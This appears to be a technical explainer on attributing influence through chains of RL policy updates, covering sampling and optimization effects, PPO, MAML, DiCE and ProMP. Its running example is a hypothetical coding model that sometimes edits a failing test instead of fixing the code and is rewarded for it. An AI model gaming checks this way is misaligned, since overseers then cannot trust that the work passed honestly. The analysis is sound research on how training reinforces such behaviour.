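# Differentiating through successive policy updates and the rollouts they produce

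## How one policy update affects later rollouts

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a program or a person scores the result, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring actions more probable. The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over actions in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). In *on-policy* training, the current policy generates each new batch of training data.

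It is hard to measure how much one piece of training data changed the final model, and on-policy training makes it harder. Researchers in training-data attribution try to estimate this effect without retraining by writing training as a chain of update steps and differentiating through it, which is called unrolling. On a fixed dataset, these steps capture all of the data's influence on the final model. In on-policy training, they miss the influence on later data, because one rewarded episode changes the policy, which then generates different episodes. Researchers who study meta-gradients, the derivatives of a training result with respect to something set before or during training, ran into the same difficulty.

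### The training loop

A *rollout* is one episode sampled from the current policy, such as one game or one completion of a prompt. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop that most later work assumes. Copies of the policy act in parallel and fill a buffer with rollouts. The training program estimates how good each action was, then passes over the buffer several times in small batches, taking one optimizer step per batch. This cycle, called a *round*, then repeats with the new policy. In an experiment on making a language model less toxic, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, ran 300 rounds. In each round they collected 64 completions and passed over them four times in batches of eight, which took 32 optimizer steps.

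Suppose a coding model has to make a failing test pass. It usually tries to repair the code, but in 1% of attempts it edits the test instead, which we treat as a single action. In one round of 64 attempts, the model edits the test once. The grader only checks whether the tests pass, so it gives that attempt a reward of 1. The optimizer steps in that round raise the probability of an edit from 1% to 1.2%. The chance that the next round contains at least one edited test then rises from 47% to 54%, and every further edit is rewarded too.

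Reward alone is a crude signal, because a reward of 1 means little if nearly every attempt earns it. The *advantage* of an action is the amount by which its result exceeds what the policy usually gets from that state, and the *baseline* is the estimate of that usual result. If attempts in the example average 0.25, the edit has an advantage of 0.75. The oldest loss built on this idea, REINFORCE, is

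$$L(\theta) = -\hat{A}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ under parameters $\theta$, and $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage. Lowering this loss makes an action with positive advantage more probable and an action with negative advantage less so.

REINFORCE suits a single step per batch of rollouts. Schulman and colleagues found that several steps on the same rollouts often led to destructively large updates. Their method, PPO, replaces the log-probability with the *importance ratio*

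$$r(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

the action's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. At the start of a round the ratio is 1 and its gradient equals that of the log-probability, so the first step matches a REINFORCE step. After that PPO needs a brake, and it comes in two forms. The clipped form maximizes

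$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action with positive advantage stops contributing a gradient once its ratio passes 1.2 (a probability of 1.2% in the test-editing case), and one with negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, these cutoffs do not bound the ratio. Gradients from other actions can still push it further.

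The other form maximizes $r\hat{A} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio between two distributions, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as measuring how far the current policy has moved from the old one. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues got 0.82 with clipping, 0.74 with the best KL penalty and −0.39 with neither.

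Training is easier to differentiate through with the KL form than with the clipped objective, which has a kink where the gradient drops abruptly to zero. Liu and colleagues chose the KL form for their data-selection method for this reason. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that the clipped loss has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample, but that coefficient is a step function at the clipping boundary, so rewriting the loss this way does not remove the kink.

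### Two ways to rerun training without one rollout

Suppose we delete the test-editing rollout from one update, rerun training from that point, and measure the final model. The quantity we measure is the *attribution target*, and the change in it is the *leave-one-out effect*. Here the target would be the probability of editing a test. In most experiments it is return (the total reward of an episode) or a proxy for it.

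Liu and colleagues delete one occurrence of a sample from one minibatch and leave the other terms of that minibatch unchanged. PPO passes over its buffer several times, so the same sample occurs more than once, and each occurrence has its own effect. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) uses a similar convention, in which the rollout still happened but the learner does not update on it.

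"Reruns what follows" can mean two things. The experimenter can train the altered policy on the later rollouts that the original run collected, or let the altered policy collect its own. These are the same with a fixed dataset, but they differ a lot in the test-editing case. Suppose the altered policy still edits tests 1% of the time, while the original policy does so 1.2% of the time. Training the altered policy on the original run's rollouts exposes it to more test edits, including any that were rewarded, than it would produce itself.

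Liu and colleagues name the two channels. The *optimization effect* is the part of a rollout's influence that passes through later parameter updates with the later rollouts held fixed. The *sampling effect* is the part that arises because a changed policy samples different rollouts. Rege derives the split from the product rule. Let $\varepsilon$ be a small change in the weight of the rollout in its update, $c$ a possible continuation (everything the learner samples afterwards), $Q_\varepsilon(c)$ the probability of that continuation, and $F_\varepsilon(c)$ the final measurement after training on it. Then, at $\varepsilon = 0$,

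$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\sum_c Q_\varepsilon(c)\,F_\varepsilon(c) \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_c Q_0(c)\,F_0'(c)}_{\text{optimization effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_c Q_0'(c)\,F_0(c)}_{\text{sampling effect}}.$$

The two parts can have opposite signs, and the sampling effect can be the larger. Rege proves this with a learner that chooses between two levers over two rounds. The target is the final probability of pulling lever 1. In the first round the learner pulls lever 1, receives a reward, and arrives at a probability of one half. Now let both levers always pay, and give that first reward slightly more weight, so that lever 1 becomes slightly more probable than one half. The update rule divides each reward by the probability of the lever pulled, so a likelier pull moves the policy less. If the second pull stays fixed, the extra weight therefore backfires: a second pull of lever 1 now gives a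 weaker push towards lever 1, and a pull of lever 0 gives a stronger push away from it. If the learner pulls afresh, however, lever 1 comes up more often. With a step size of 2, a second pull of lever 1 leaves its final probability at 98%, against 2% after a pull of lever 0. Rege's formulas then give a derivative of about −0.02 with the second pull fixed and +0.25 with it resampled. (Rege's verbal account of the reversal has the learner correcting itself after a reward of zero. That cannot be right for this update rule, in which a zero reward changes nothing. The proof uses a reward of one.)

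A step size of 2 is far larger than practical learning rates. Rege also shows that in the same kind of bandit, the gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the policy's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. This favors the fixed-rollout answer at practical learning rates. But the result does not apply to a rare behavior such as the test edit, because its probability is close to 0.

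### Why a sampled action has no useful derivative

With the later rollouts fixed, each update is a differentiable function of the parameters, but the sampling that produces those rollouts is not. To choose an action, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and, for example, edits the test if the number is below 0.01. Raising that threshold by a millionth leaves the action unchanged for nearly every random number. The derivative of the action with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it does not exist where the random number equals the threshold.

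Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, gave this as a reason that direct gradient-based analysis cannot follow influence through data collection, and they confined their own attribution method to a single round. The obstacle is real for an individual sample. It disappears for an average over samples, because the *probability* of each sample is a smooth function of the parameters. For any function $g$ of a rollout $x$ that the policy samples with probability $p_\theta(x)$,

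$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[g(x)] &= \sum_x g(x)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) \\
&= \sum_x p_\theta(x)\, g(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle line holds because the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$. The last line is an average over samples, so a program can estimate it from rollouts it already has. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$ is called the *score function*. REINFORCE is this identity with $g$ set to the reward. Setting $g$ to the rollout's contribution to a later parameter update instead gives the sampling effect, and the resulting terms in a meta-gradient are called the *sampling correction*.

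The identity also justifies subtracting a constant baseline from $g$. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the score averages to zero and the baseline doesn't change the expected result.

The score-function estimator gives noisy derivatives. Let $g$ be 1 if a rollout edits a test and 0 otherwise. The average of $g$ is the probability of an edit, so its derivative with respect to that probability is 1. If the probability is 1%, the score-function estimate is 100 for one rollout in a hundred, on average, and 0 for the rest. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed et al., 2019) surveys the alternatives. The best known is the pathwise estimator, which requires writing a sample as a smooth function of outside noise, for example a robot's torque as a mean plus a random disturbance. It doesn't apply directly to a choice between tokens, which has no such smooth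 form.

If the policy influences later data only through its actions, the environment's own probabilities drop out, and the score of a whole rollout is the sum of the scores of its actions. Rege shows that without this condition, knowing the original probability of every continuation and the result of training on each one is not enough to work out the sampling effect, which also depends on how those probabilities change with the policy. When the condition holds, the score function gives that change.

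### From a derivative to a predicted removal

The *gradient* of a loss is the list of its first derivatives, one per parameter, and an optimizer step moves the parameters against it. The *Hessian* is the table of second derivatives, which give the change in each gradient entry as each parameter changes. Attribution requires the Hessian because a small shift in the policy's parameters also changes the gradient at the next step. If the shift is $\delta$ and the Hessian is $H$, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store. Automatic differentiation can compute $H\delta$, called a *Hessian-vector product*, without forming $H$, using about as much compute as a few gradients. This product is the main operation in every unrolling method.

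The outcome of all this is a derivative, which describes tiny changes, while a removal is a whole one. To get from one to the other, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example a weight $w_i$, equal to 1 in the actual run and 0 if the example is absent, and extend the tangent line:

$$f(\mathbf{w}) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \nabla f(\mathbf{1})\cdot(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{1}).$$

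Here $f(\mathbf{w})$ is the attribution target after training with weights $\mathbf{w}$. This *first-order approximation* predicts that removing example $i$ changes the target by $-\partial f/\partial w_i$, and that removing a group changes it by the sum of the individual effects. The prediction is accurate only to the extent that the target changes linearly with the weights. Ilyas and Engstrom explain that doubling a small change of weight should roughly double its effect, but that many standard training setups are too erratic for this to hold. The approximation can include the sampling effect if the derivative does, and Liu and colleagues derive a recursion that carries both effects through PPO.

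### One run or the average over runs

Training twice on the same data with different random seeds gives two different models. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore split the error of any attribution prediction into the distance between the prediction and the average outcome over seeds, which a better method can reduce, and the scatter of individual runs around that average, which no method can reduce. They avoid the scatter by fixing the initialization and the order of the data, so that the prediction concerns one specific model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead take the whole distribution over runs as the target. They find that an example can change that distribution drastically without necessarily moving its mean.

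Whether to fix the random numbers is partly a matter of taste on fixed data, but in on-policy training it determines whether the derivative includes a sampling effect. Suppose the experimenter fixes every random number, including those used to sample actions. A small enough change in one rollout's weight then changes no later action, so the derivative for this particular run contains only the optimization effect. Deleting the rollout is a larger change and may alter a later action, after which the runs with and without it diverge. The derivative does not indicate when this will happen.

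The score function instead gives the sensitivity of an average. Rege's average covers all continuations of one history that ends with the rollout in question. An average over complete runs would include many in which that rollout never occurred. For the test-editing model, the single-run derivative measures how much the early reward contributed, given the edits the model went on to sample. The average-run derivative also counts how much more likely the reward made those edits. An auditor of one finished model may want the single-run derivative, but a developer deciding whether to repair the grader before the next run needs the average-run derivative. The two are easy to confuse because an estimator that takes all its rollouts from one run can still be estimating the average, though with a lot of noise.

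### Checking scores against retraining

Most tests of attribution scores in reinforcement learning delete many samples at once and retrain, because deleting a single rollout usually changes the final policy much less than the randomness of retraining does, as Liu and colleagues note. *TRAK* (2023) introduced the standard measure, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). The experimenter draws random subsets of the training data, adds up the attribution scores within each subset, retrains without that subset, and records the change in the target. The LDS is the rank correlation between the sums and the changes. It is 1 if the scores rank the subsets perfectly and about 0 if they are useless. For their main test, Liu and colleagues removed 100 subsets of 4,096 samples and retrained 32 times without each, resampling the later rollouts every time, so their LDS tests the scores against the average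 change over those runs.

The LDS compares only orderings, so it cannot detect a wrong scale. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves a rank correlation unchanged. An estimator whose predicted effects are all ten times too large can therefore score a perfect 1.

Noise in the retrained models also drags the score toward zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. If $\rho$ is the correlation with the true average outcomes, the experimenter can expect to observe

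$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $R$ is the number of retrainings per subset and $\lambda$ is the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For a small image classifier they estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43. A true correlation of 0.80 would then show up as 0.62 with five retrainings per subset and as 0.38 with one. A low LDS can therefore come from a good estimator and noisy retraining. Comparisons between estimators hold up better, since the formula shrinks the scores of all methods tested on the same retrained models by the same factor.

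## 2017 to 2018: the missing sampling term in meta-reinforcement learning

Researchers first differentiated through policy updates to train policies that learn new tasks quickly, not for attribution. *Meta-learning* means training a model on many tasks so that it can learn the next one from little data. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced MAML, a method that searches for starting parameters from which one or a few ordinary gradient steps on a new task give good results. In reinforcement learning, the new task might be an unfamiliar maze that the policy can try only a few times before it is evaluated.

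With one step of size $\alpha$ on a loss $L$, the adapted parameters are $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L(\theta)$. MAML adjusts $\theta$ to lower $L(\theta')$, summed over tasks. Because $\theta'$ depends on $\theta$ through a gradient, the chain rule brings in the Hessian:

$$\nabla_\theta\, L(\theta') = \big(I - \alpha\nabla^2 L(\theta)\big)\,\nabla L(\theta'),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. On fixed data this is the whole derivative, and a program can compute it with one Hessian-vector product.

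In reinforcement learning, the starting policy also collects the data for the first update. Finn and colleagues note that each further update needs new samples from the current policy. The starting parameters therefore affect the final return because the updates begin from them (the optimization effect) and because they influence which rollouts the updates learn from (the sampling effect). Here, both effects act over a handful of updates instead of a whole training run.

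### What MAML left out

The original MAML code mistakenly captured only the optimization effect. $L(\theta)$ is an average over the rollouts that $\pi_\theta$ samples. A program cannot compute that average exactly, so it estimates the gradient from a batch by multiplying each rollout's score by its return. When the program differentiates this estimate, it treats the batch as constant, so the result includes how each rollout's gradient changes but omits how the distribution of rollouts changes.

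Later papers disagree about the source of the error. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) traces it to the derivation, which did not average over the rollouts collected before the update. *ProMP* (Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues, 2018) and *ES-MAML* (2019) treat the theory as sound and attribute the error to the code. They agree that, as *MAME* (2019) describes it, MAML finds a policy that adapts quickly once it has relevant experience but does not train the policy to gather that experience.

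### The gradient over K updates

Al-Shedivat and colleagues derived a gradient that includes the missing part, for any number of updates. Let $\theta_0 = \theta$ be the starting parameters. At update $k$, the policy $\pi_{\theta_k}$ samples a batch $D_k$ of $N$ rollouts, and the learner takes a REINFORCE step:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{\tau\in D_k} R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_k}(\tau).$$

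Here $R(\tau)$ is the return of rollout $\tau$. After $K$ updates the final policy samples one more rollout $\tau'$, and its return is the result to improve. The average result is a sum over every possible sequence of batches:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{D_0,\dots,D_{K-1},\,\tau'} P(D_0\mid\theta_0)\cdots P(D_{K-1}\mid\theta_{K-1})\;P(\tau'\mid\theta_K)\;R(\tau').$$

For any given sequence of batches, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_K$ are ordinary differentiable functions of $\theta$. The return of a given rollout does not depend on $\theta$ at all, which leaves only the product of $K+1$ probabilities to differentiate. The derivative of a product is the product times the sum of the derivatives of the logarithms. The environment's own probabilities drop out, and so

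$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau')\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_K}(\tau') + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\sum_{\tau\in D_k}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_k}(\tau)\Big)\Big].$$

Every gradient here is with respect to the starting parameters, not the parameters at update $k$. The chain rule links the two through the matrix $M_k = d\theta_k/d\theta$, which gives the shift in $\theta_k$ that results from a small shift in the start, with the batches fixed. It begins as $M_0 = I$ and grows by one factor per update:

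$$M_{k+1} = \Big(I + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{\tau\in D_k} R(\tau)\,\nabla^2\log\pi_{\theta_k}(\tau)\Big)M_k .$$

With two updates, the formula has three terms:

- The term for $\tau'$ carries a shift in the start through both updates to the final policy, with both batches fixed. This is the optimization effect, and it is all that MAML's code computed.
- The term for $D_0$ is the score of the first batch. It accounts for the starting policy's influence on which rollouts the first update uses.
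- The term for $D_1$ accounts for a longer route. A shift in the start changes $\theta_1$ through the first update, and the changed $\theta_1$ samples a different second batch.

In general, the sampling correction consists of $K$ such terms, one per batch. Computing them requires only the scores of the rollouts already collected. The estimate is unbiased, but each added batch of scores makes it noisier.

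Al-Shedivat and colleagues used the method to train simulated sumo wrestlers that adapt between bouts with the same opponent. They differentiated through only three updates, whereas Liu and colleagues took 9,600 steps in their toxicity experiment. Even with three updates, they had to clip the adaptation steps, which tended to explode early in training, and they used batches of 8,000 episodes. When they tried to chain the updates from one opponent or task to the next, training often diverged, so they restarted each chain from $\theta$.

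*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presented the same two-part gradient for a single update, under the name E-MAML. Stadie and colleagues also interpreted and tested the correction, which rewards early rollouts for the return that follows the update and ignores the return of the early rollouts themselves. They expected this to encourage exploration but left open whether that interpretation is right. Pieter Abbeel, a co-author of MAML, co-authored both corrections.

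Krazy World, the test environment, is a grid in which the meaning of each color changes from one world to the next. A square might give a reward, block the way or kill the agent, and the agent has to find out which. On 64 held-out worlds, E-MAML learned faster than MAML, but MAML eventually reached a similar score. E-MAML also did better on a set of mazes. The sampling correction therefore helped where early exploration mattered, but MAML's score on Krazy World shows that training can succeed without it.

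### The weight of one rollout

Al-Shedivat and colleagues differentiated with respect to the starting parameters and the step sizes, but the derivation works for anything that influences the chain of updates. To turn it into an attribution formula, let $w$ be the weight of one rollout $\tau^*$ in update $s$, equal to 1 in the actual run. This weight has no influence on anything sampled before or during that update, so the terms for those batches vanish. Let $v_k = d\theta_k/dw$ be the resulting shift in the parameters. It starts as the rollout's own contribution to its update, and each later update changes it:

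$$
\begin{aligned}
v_{s+1} &= \frac{\alpha}{N}\,R(\tau^*)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_s}(\tau^*), \\
v_{k+1} &= \Big(I + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{\tau\in D_k}R(\tau)\,\nabla^2\log\pi_{\theta_k}(\tau)\Big)v_k .
\end{aligned}
$$

With $f(\theta_K)$ as the attribution target,

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}[f(\theta_K)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\nabla f(\theta_K)\cdot v_K}_{\text{optimization effect}} + \underbrace{f(\theta_K)\sum_{k=s+1}^{K-1}\sum_{\tau\in D_k}\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_k}(\tau)\cdot v_k}_{\text{sampling effect}}\Big],$$

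where the average covers all continuations of the history that ends with update $s$. This is the product rule from the discussion of Rege's bandit, written out for a chain of REINFORCE steps.

In the test-editing case, $v_k$ points in a direction that makes edits more likely. Each later rollout that contains an edit has a positive score along $v_k$, and each rollout without an edit has a slightly negative one. If runs that happen to sample more edits end with a higher edit probability, the products average to a positive sampling effect.

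### A bandit with one rewarded arm

The figures in the following example follow from the formulas above, but the example itself is not from any of these papers. Take a *two-armed bandit*, a task in which the policy pulls one of two levers, called arms, and the episode ends. Arm one gives a reward of 1 and arm two gives 0. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of pulling arm one through the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, whose slope is $p(1-p)$. Let $p = 0.1$, with a step size of 1 and a batch of one pull.

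The score is $1-p = 0.9$ for arm one and $-p = -0.1$ for arm two. REINFORCE therefore raises $\theta$ by 0.9 after a pull of arm one and leaves it unchanged after a pull of arm two, because the reward for arm two is zero.

Suppose an earlier rollout has shifted $\theta$ by a tiny amount. If the next pull is held fixed at arm one, the new parameter is $\theta + (1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $1 - p(1-p) = 0.91$, so the shift shrinks by 9%. If the pull is arm two, the shift does not change. Arm one is pulled 10% of the time, so the average multiplier is $0.1\times 0.91 + 0.9\times 1 = 0.991$.

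The sampling effect is the average of the target times the score. The target here is the new value of $\theta$. Subtracting the old value as a constant baseline leaves the update times the score, which averages $0.1\times 0.9\times 0.9 = 0.081$.

| | Arm one (10% of pulls) | Arm two (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to $\theta$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Multiplier on the shift, pull held fixed | 0.91 | 1 | 0.991 |
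| Update times score | 0.81 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Sum of the last two rows | 1.72 | 1 | 1.072 |

The expected new parameter is $\theta + p(1-p)$, and its exact derivative is $1 + p(1-p)(1-2p) = 1.072$, which matches the sum. As a check, raising $\theta$ by 0.1 raises the expected new parameter by 0.1074, with the excess over 0.1072 due to curvature. The earlier rollout's effect grows because a policy that pulls arm one more often receives more rewards for pulling it. Holding the pull fixed leaves this out, so the effect appears to fade slightly.

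These differences add up. Let the policy learn until $p$ reaches 0.5, in steps small enough that the luck of single pulls averages out. (With a step size of 0.01 this takes about 1,330 updates.) With the pulls fixed, each update multiplies the shift by $1-\alpha p^2(1-p)$ on average, while $\theta$ itself rises by $\alpha p(1-p)$. The logarithm of the shift therefore falls by $p$ for every unit that $\theta$ rises. Integrating along the path gives a total multiplier of

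$$\frac{1-p_{\text{end}}}{1-p_{\text{start}}} = \frac{0.5}{0.9} = 0.56.$$

In this limit every run follows the same curve, so a run with a slightly higher starting $\theta$ is the original run a moment ahead. The gap in $\theta$ between them equals this head start in time multiplied by the current speed of learning. That speed is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the true multiplier for the gap is $0.25/0.09 = 2.78$.

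The true multiplier, 2.78, is exactly 5 times the 0.56 found with the pulls held fixed. The policy's rate of pulling arm one also grows by a factor of 5, from 10% to 50%. In general, the ratio of the two multipliers is $p_{\text{end}}/p_{\text{start}}$. For a behavior that rises from 1% to 50%, the ratio would be 50, since the true multiplier is about 25 and the multiplier with the pulls held fixed is 0.51.

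This is consistent with Rege's result that the gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate. In this bandit, the gap that a single later update adds to a rollout's measured effect also shrinks in that way. But halving the learning rate doubles the number of updates needed to reach 50% and halves the rollout's own effect, so the relative error over the whole climb stays the same. Small learning rates therefore make the fixed-rollout answer safer only when the policy does not move far.

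### A loss that differentiates correctly twice

Al-Shedivat and colleagues and Stadie and colleagues derived their corrections by hand. In *DiCE* (2018), Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues sought a loss that standard software could differentiate any number of times, with every derivative correct on average. The usual REINFORCE loss is correct only for the first derivative, because the program replaces the reward term with a sampled number, which loses the term's dependence on the parameters.

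Reapplying the score-function identity for each derivative is laborious, and it can still fail if the usual rule treats sampled costs as constants. Foerster and colleagues give an example in which the reward itself depends on the parameter. A coin lands heads with probability $\theta$ and pays $1-\theta$ for heads and $1+\theta$ for tails. The expected payment is $1+\theta-2\theta^2$, so the second derivative is $-4$, but applying the usual rule twice gives $-2$. The same error can occur in reinforcement learning when the reward includes a term computed from the policy, such as a bonus for varied actions.

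Their remedy is an operator called *MagicBox*. For a set $\mathcal{W}$ of sampled actions, it is

$$\square(\mathcal{W}) = \exp\big(\ell - \bot(\ell)\big), \qquad \ell = \sum_{a\in\mathcal{W}}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The symbol $\bot$ is an instruction, available in all common libraries, to keep a number's value but treat its derivative as zero. The exponent is therefore zero and the box always equals 1, so it doesn't change the value of the loss. But the derivative of the box is the box times the sum of the actions' scores. Because this derivative still contains the box, differentiating again produces the scores again.

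In reinforcement learning, the DiCE objective multiplies each reward by the box of all actions taken up to that point. Foerster and colleagues prove that its derivatives of every order are correct on average. They also add a term that multiplies the baseline by one minus the box. This term equals zero but reduces the noise in the derivatives. The objective works with Hessian-vector products.

In the bandit, the DiCE objective for a pull of arm one is the box times 1. Its first derivative is the score, 0.9, so the update does not change. Its second derivative is the square of the score plus the derivative of the score, $0.81 - 0.09 = 0.72$. Differentiating through the update then gives 1.72 for arm one and 1 for arm two, as in the last row of the table.

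Foerster and colleagues ran a numerical test on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The game's exact derivatives are known. With 100,000 samples, the estimated gradient had a correlation of 0.999 with the true gradient, and the estimated Hessian had a correlation of 0.97 with the true Hessian.

They then trained agents that differentiate through their opponent's next few learning steps, collecting new rollouts after each step. The agents learned to cooperate using batches of 64, whereas an earlier method with hand-derived corrections had needed batches of about 4,000. The chain of updates was still short, but the experiment showed that ordinary software could differentiate through several updates and include the effect of sampling in each.

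### The same update with an importance ratio

Writing the box as an importance ratio connects it to PPO. The exponential of a log-probability is the probability, so the box for one action equals $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\bot(\pi_\theta(a\mid s))$, where the denominator is the current probability, held constant. Rothfuss and colleagues describe this ratio as a "dry" importance weight.

Now repeat the bandit update with the importance-ratio loss. For a pull of arm one, the learner raises the ratio $p/p_{\text{old}}$, where $p_{\text{old}} = 0.1$ is a recorded number. The gradient of the ratio is $p(1-p)/p_{\text{old}}$. At the start of the round this equals $1-p = 0.9$, the same update that REINFORCE makes. The derivative of that gradient is

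$$\frac{p(1-p)(1-2p)}{p_{\text{old}}} = 0.9\times 0.8 = 0.72,$$

so the multiplier on an earlier shift is 1.72 after arm one and 1 after arm two. The average is 1.072. Differentiating with the pull held fixed now gives the exact answer, with no sampling correction.

The reason is that the loss adjusts the weight of each rollout in place of the frequency with which it occurs. Averaged over pulls from the old policy, the objective is

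$$\sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,R(x) = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\,R(x),$$

which is the expected reward of the new policy. All its derivatives are correct, including those that describe a change in sampling. The corresponding average for REINFORCE contains $\log p_\theta(x)$ in place of the ratio. The two have the same gradient at the start of the round, but their second derivatives differ by the square of the score. In the bandit that difference averages 0.081, the whole sampling effect.

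This equivalence holds only if the program keeps the old probabilities constant. If it recomputes them with the shifted policy, the ratio starts at 1 again and the multiplier drops back to 0.991. If it keeps them constant but also adds a score-function correction, it counts the sampling effect twice and the multiplier becomes $1.072 + 0.081 = 1.153$. The phrase "with the later rollouts fixed" is therefore ambiguous for PPO, whose loss contains this ratio. Liu and colleagues write each update as a function of both the parameters being updated and the parameters that sampled the rollouts, which keeps the two roles separate.

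### Rollouts with several actions

A bandit episode has one action, but most rollouts have many, and early actions determine which states the later ones start from. To correct fully for a changed policy, a program has to multiply the ratios of all the actions up to each reward, as DiCE does. That product makes the second derivative noisy. Rothfuss and colleagues looked for a cheaper version by splitting the Hessian of the expected return into parts. Let $u_t$ be the score of action $t$, and $G_t$ the sum of rewards from that action onward. The Hessian is $\mathcal{H}_1 + \mathcal{H}_2 + \mathcal{H}_{12} + \mathcal{H}_{12}^\top$, with

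$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{H}_2 &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla u_t\Big], \\
\mathcal{H}_1 &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,u_t u_t^\top\Big], \\
\mathcal{H}_{12} &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t<t'} G_{t'}\,u_t u_{t'}^\top\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The original MAML code computed only $\mathcal{H}_2$, which describes how each sampled action's gradient changes. $\mathcal{H}_1$ pairs each action's score with itself and accounts for the change in how often the policy chooses that action in a given state. $\mathcal{H}_{12}$, the hardest of the three to estimate, pairs the scores of different actions in the same rollout, so it captures how early choices affect what happens later.

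Rothfuss and colleagues dropped $\mathcal{H}_{12}$. Their *low-variance curvature* (LVC) surrogate gives each action a box of its own:

$$J^{\text{LVC}} = \sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\bot(\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t))}\,G_t .$$

On average, the surrogate's second derivative is $\mathcal{H}_1+\mathcal{H}_2$. This amounts to assuming that a small change in the policy changes its choices in each state but not how often it reaches that state. The complete algorithm, ProMP, replaces the constant denominator with the recorded probability from the policy that sampled the rollouts. At that policy, the new expression has the same derivatives as the surrogate. ProMP's inner update therefore uses PPO's unclipped per-action ratio. The bandit calculation is the simplest case, with one action per episode, so $\mathcal{H}_{12}$ is zero and the surrogate is exact.

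Rothfuss and colleagues also changed how early rollouts receive credit. E-MAML multiplies the score of an early rollout by the final return, so all the rollouts in a batch share credit for a good outcome. Differentiating through the expected update gives each rollout credit according to how well its contribution to the update aligns with the direction that improves the final policy. (Researchers later disputed whether an expected update can replace the sampled one that a learner actually takes.) In a two-dimensional task with the goal hidden in one of four corners, MAML failed to learn a useful search, E-MAML learned long, random paths, and a policy trained with the LVC surrogate visited each corner in turn.

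On six simulated locomotion tasks, the surrogate also beat DiCE, MAML and E-MAML when all four used the same plain optimizer. DiCE learned slowly, although its derivatives are unbiased. In the three tasks where Rothfuss and colleagues measured the noise, the standard deviation of DiCE's meta-gradients was on average 60% higher than the surrogate's. MAML and E-MAML performed about equally well, which Rothfuss and colleagues took as evidence that E-MAML's way of assigning credit is ineffective. The choice of tasks may also explain the similar results, because exploration has little chance to help on a task that a policy can learn quickly. Stadie and colleagues had dismissed one of the six, the simulated runner half-cheetah, as a weak benchmark because a policy can learn it in a few gradient steps from a random start.

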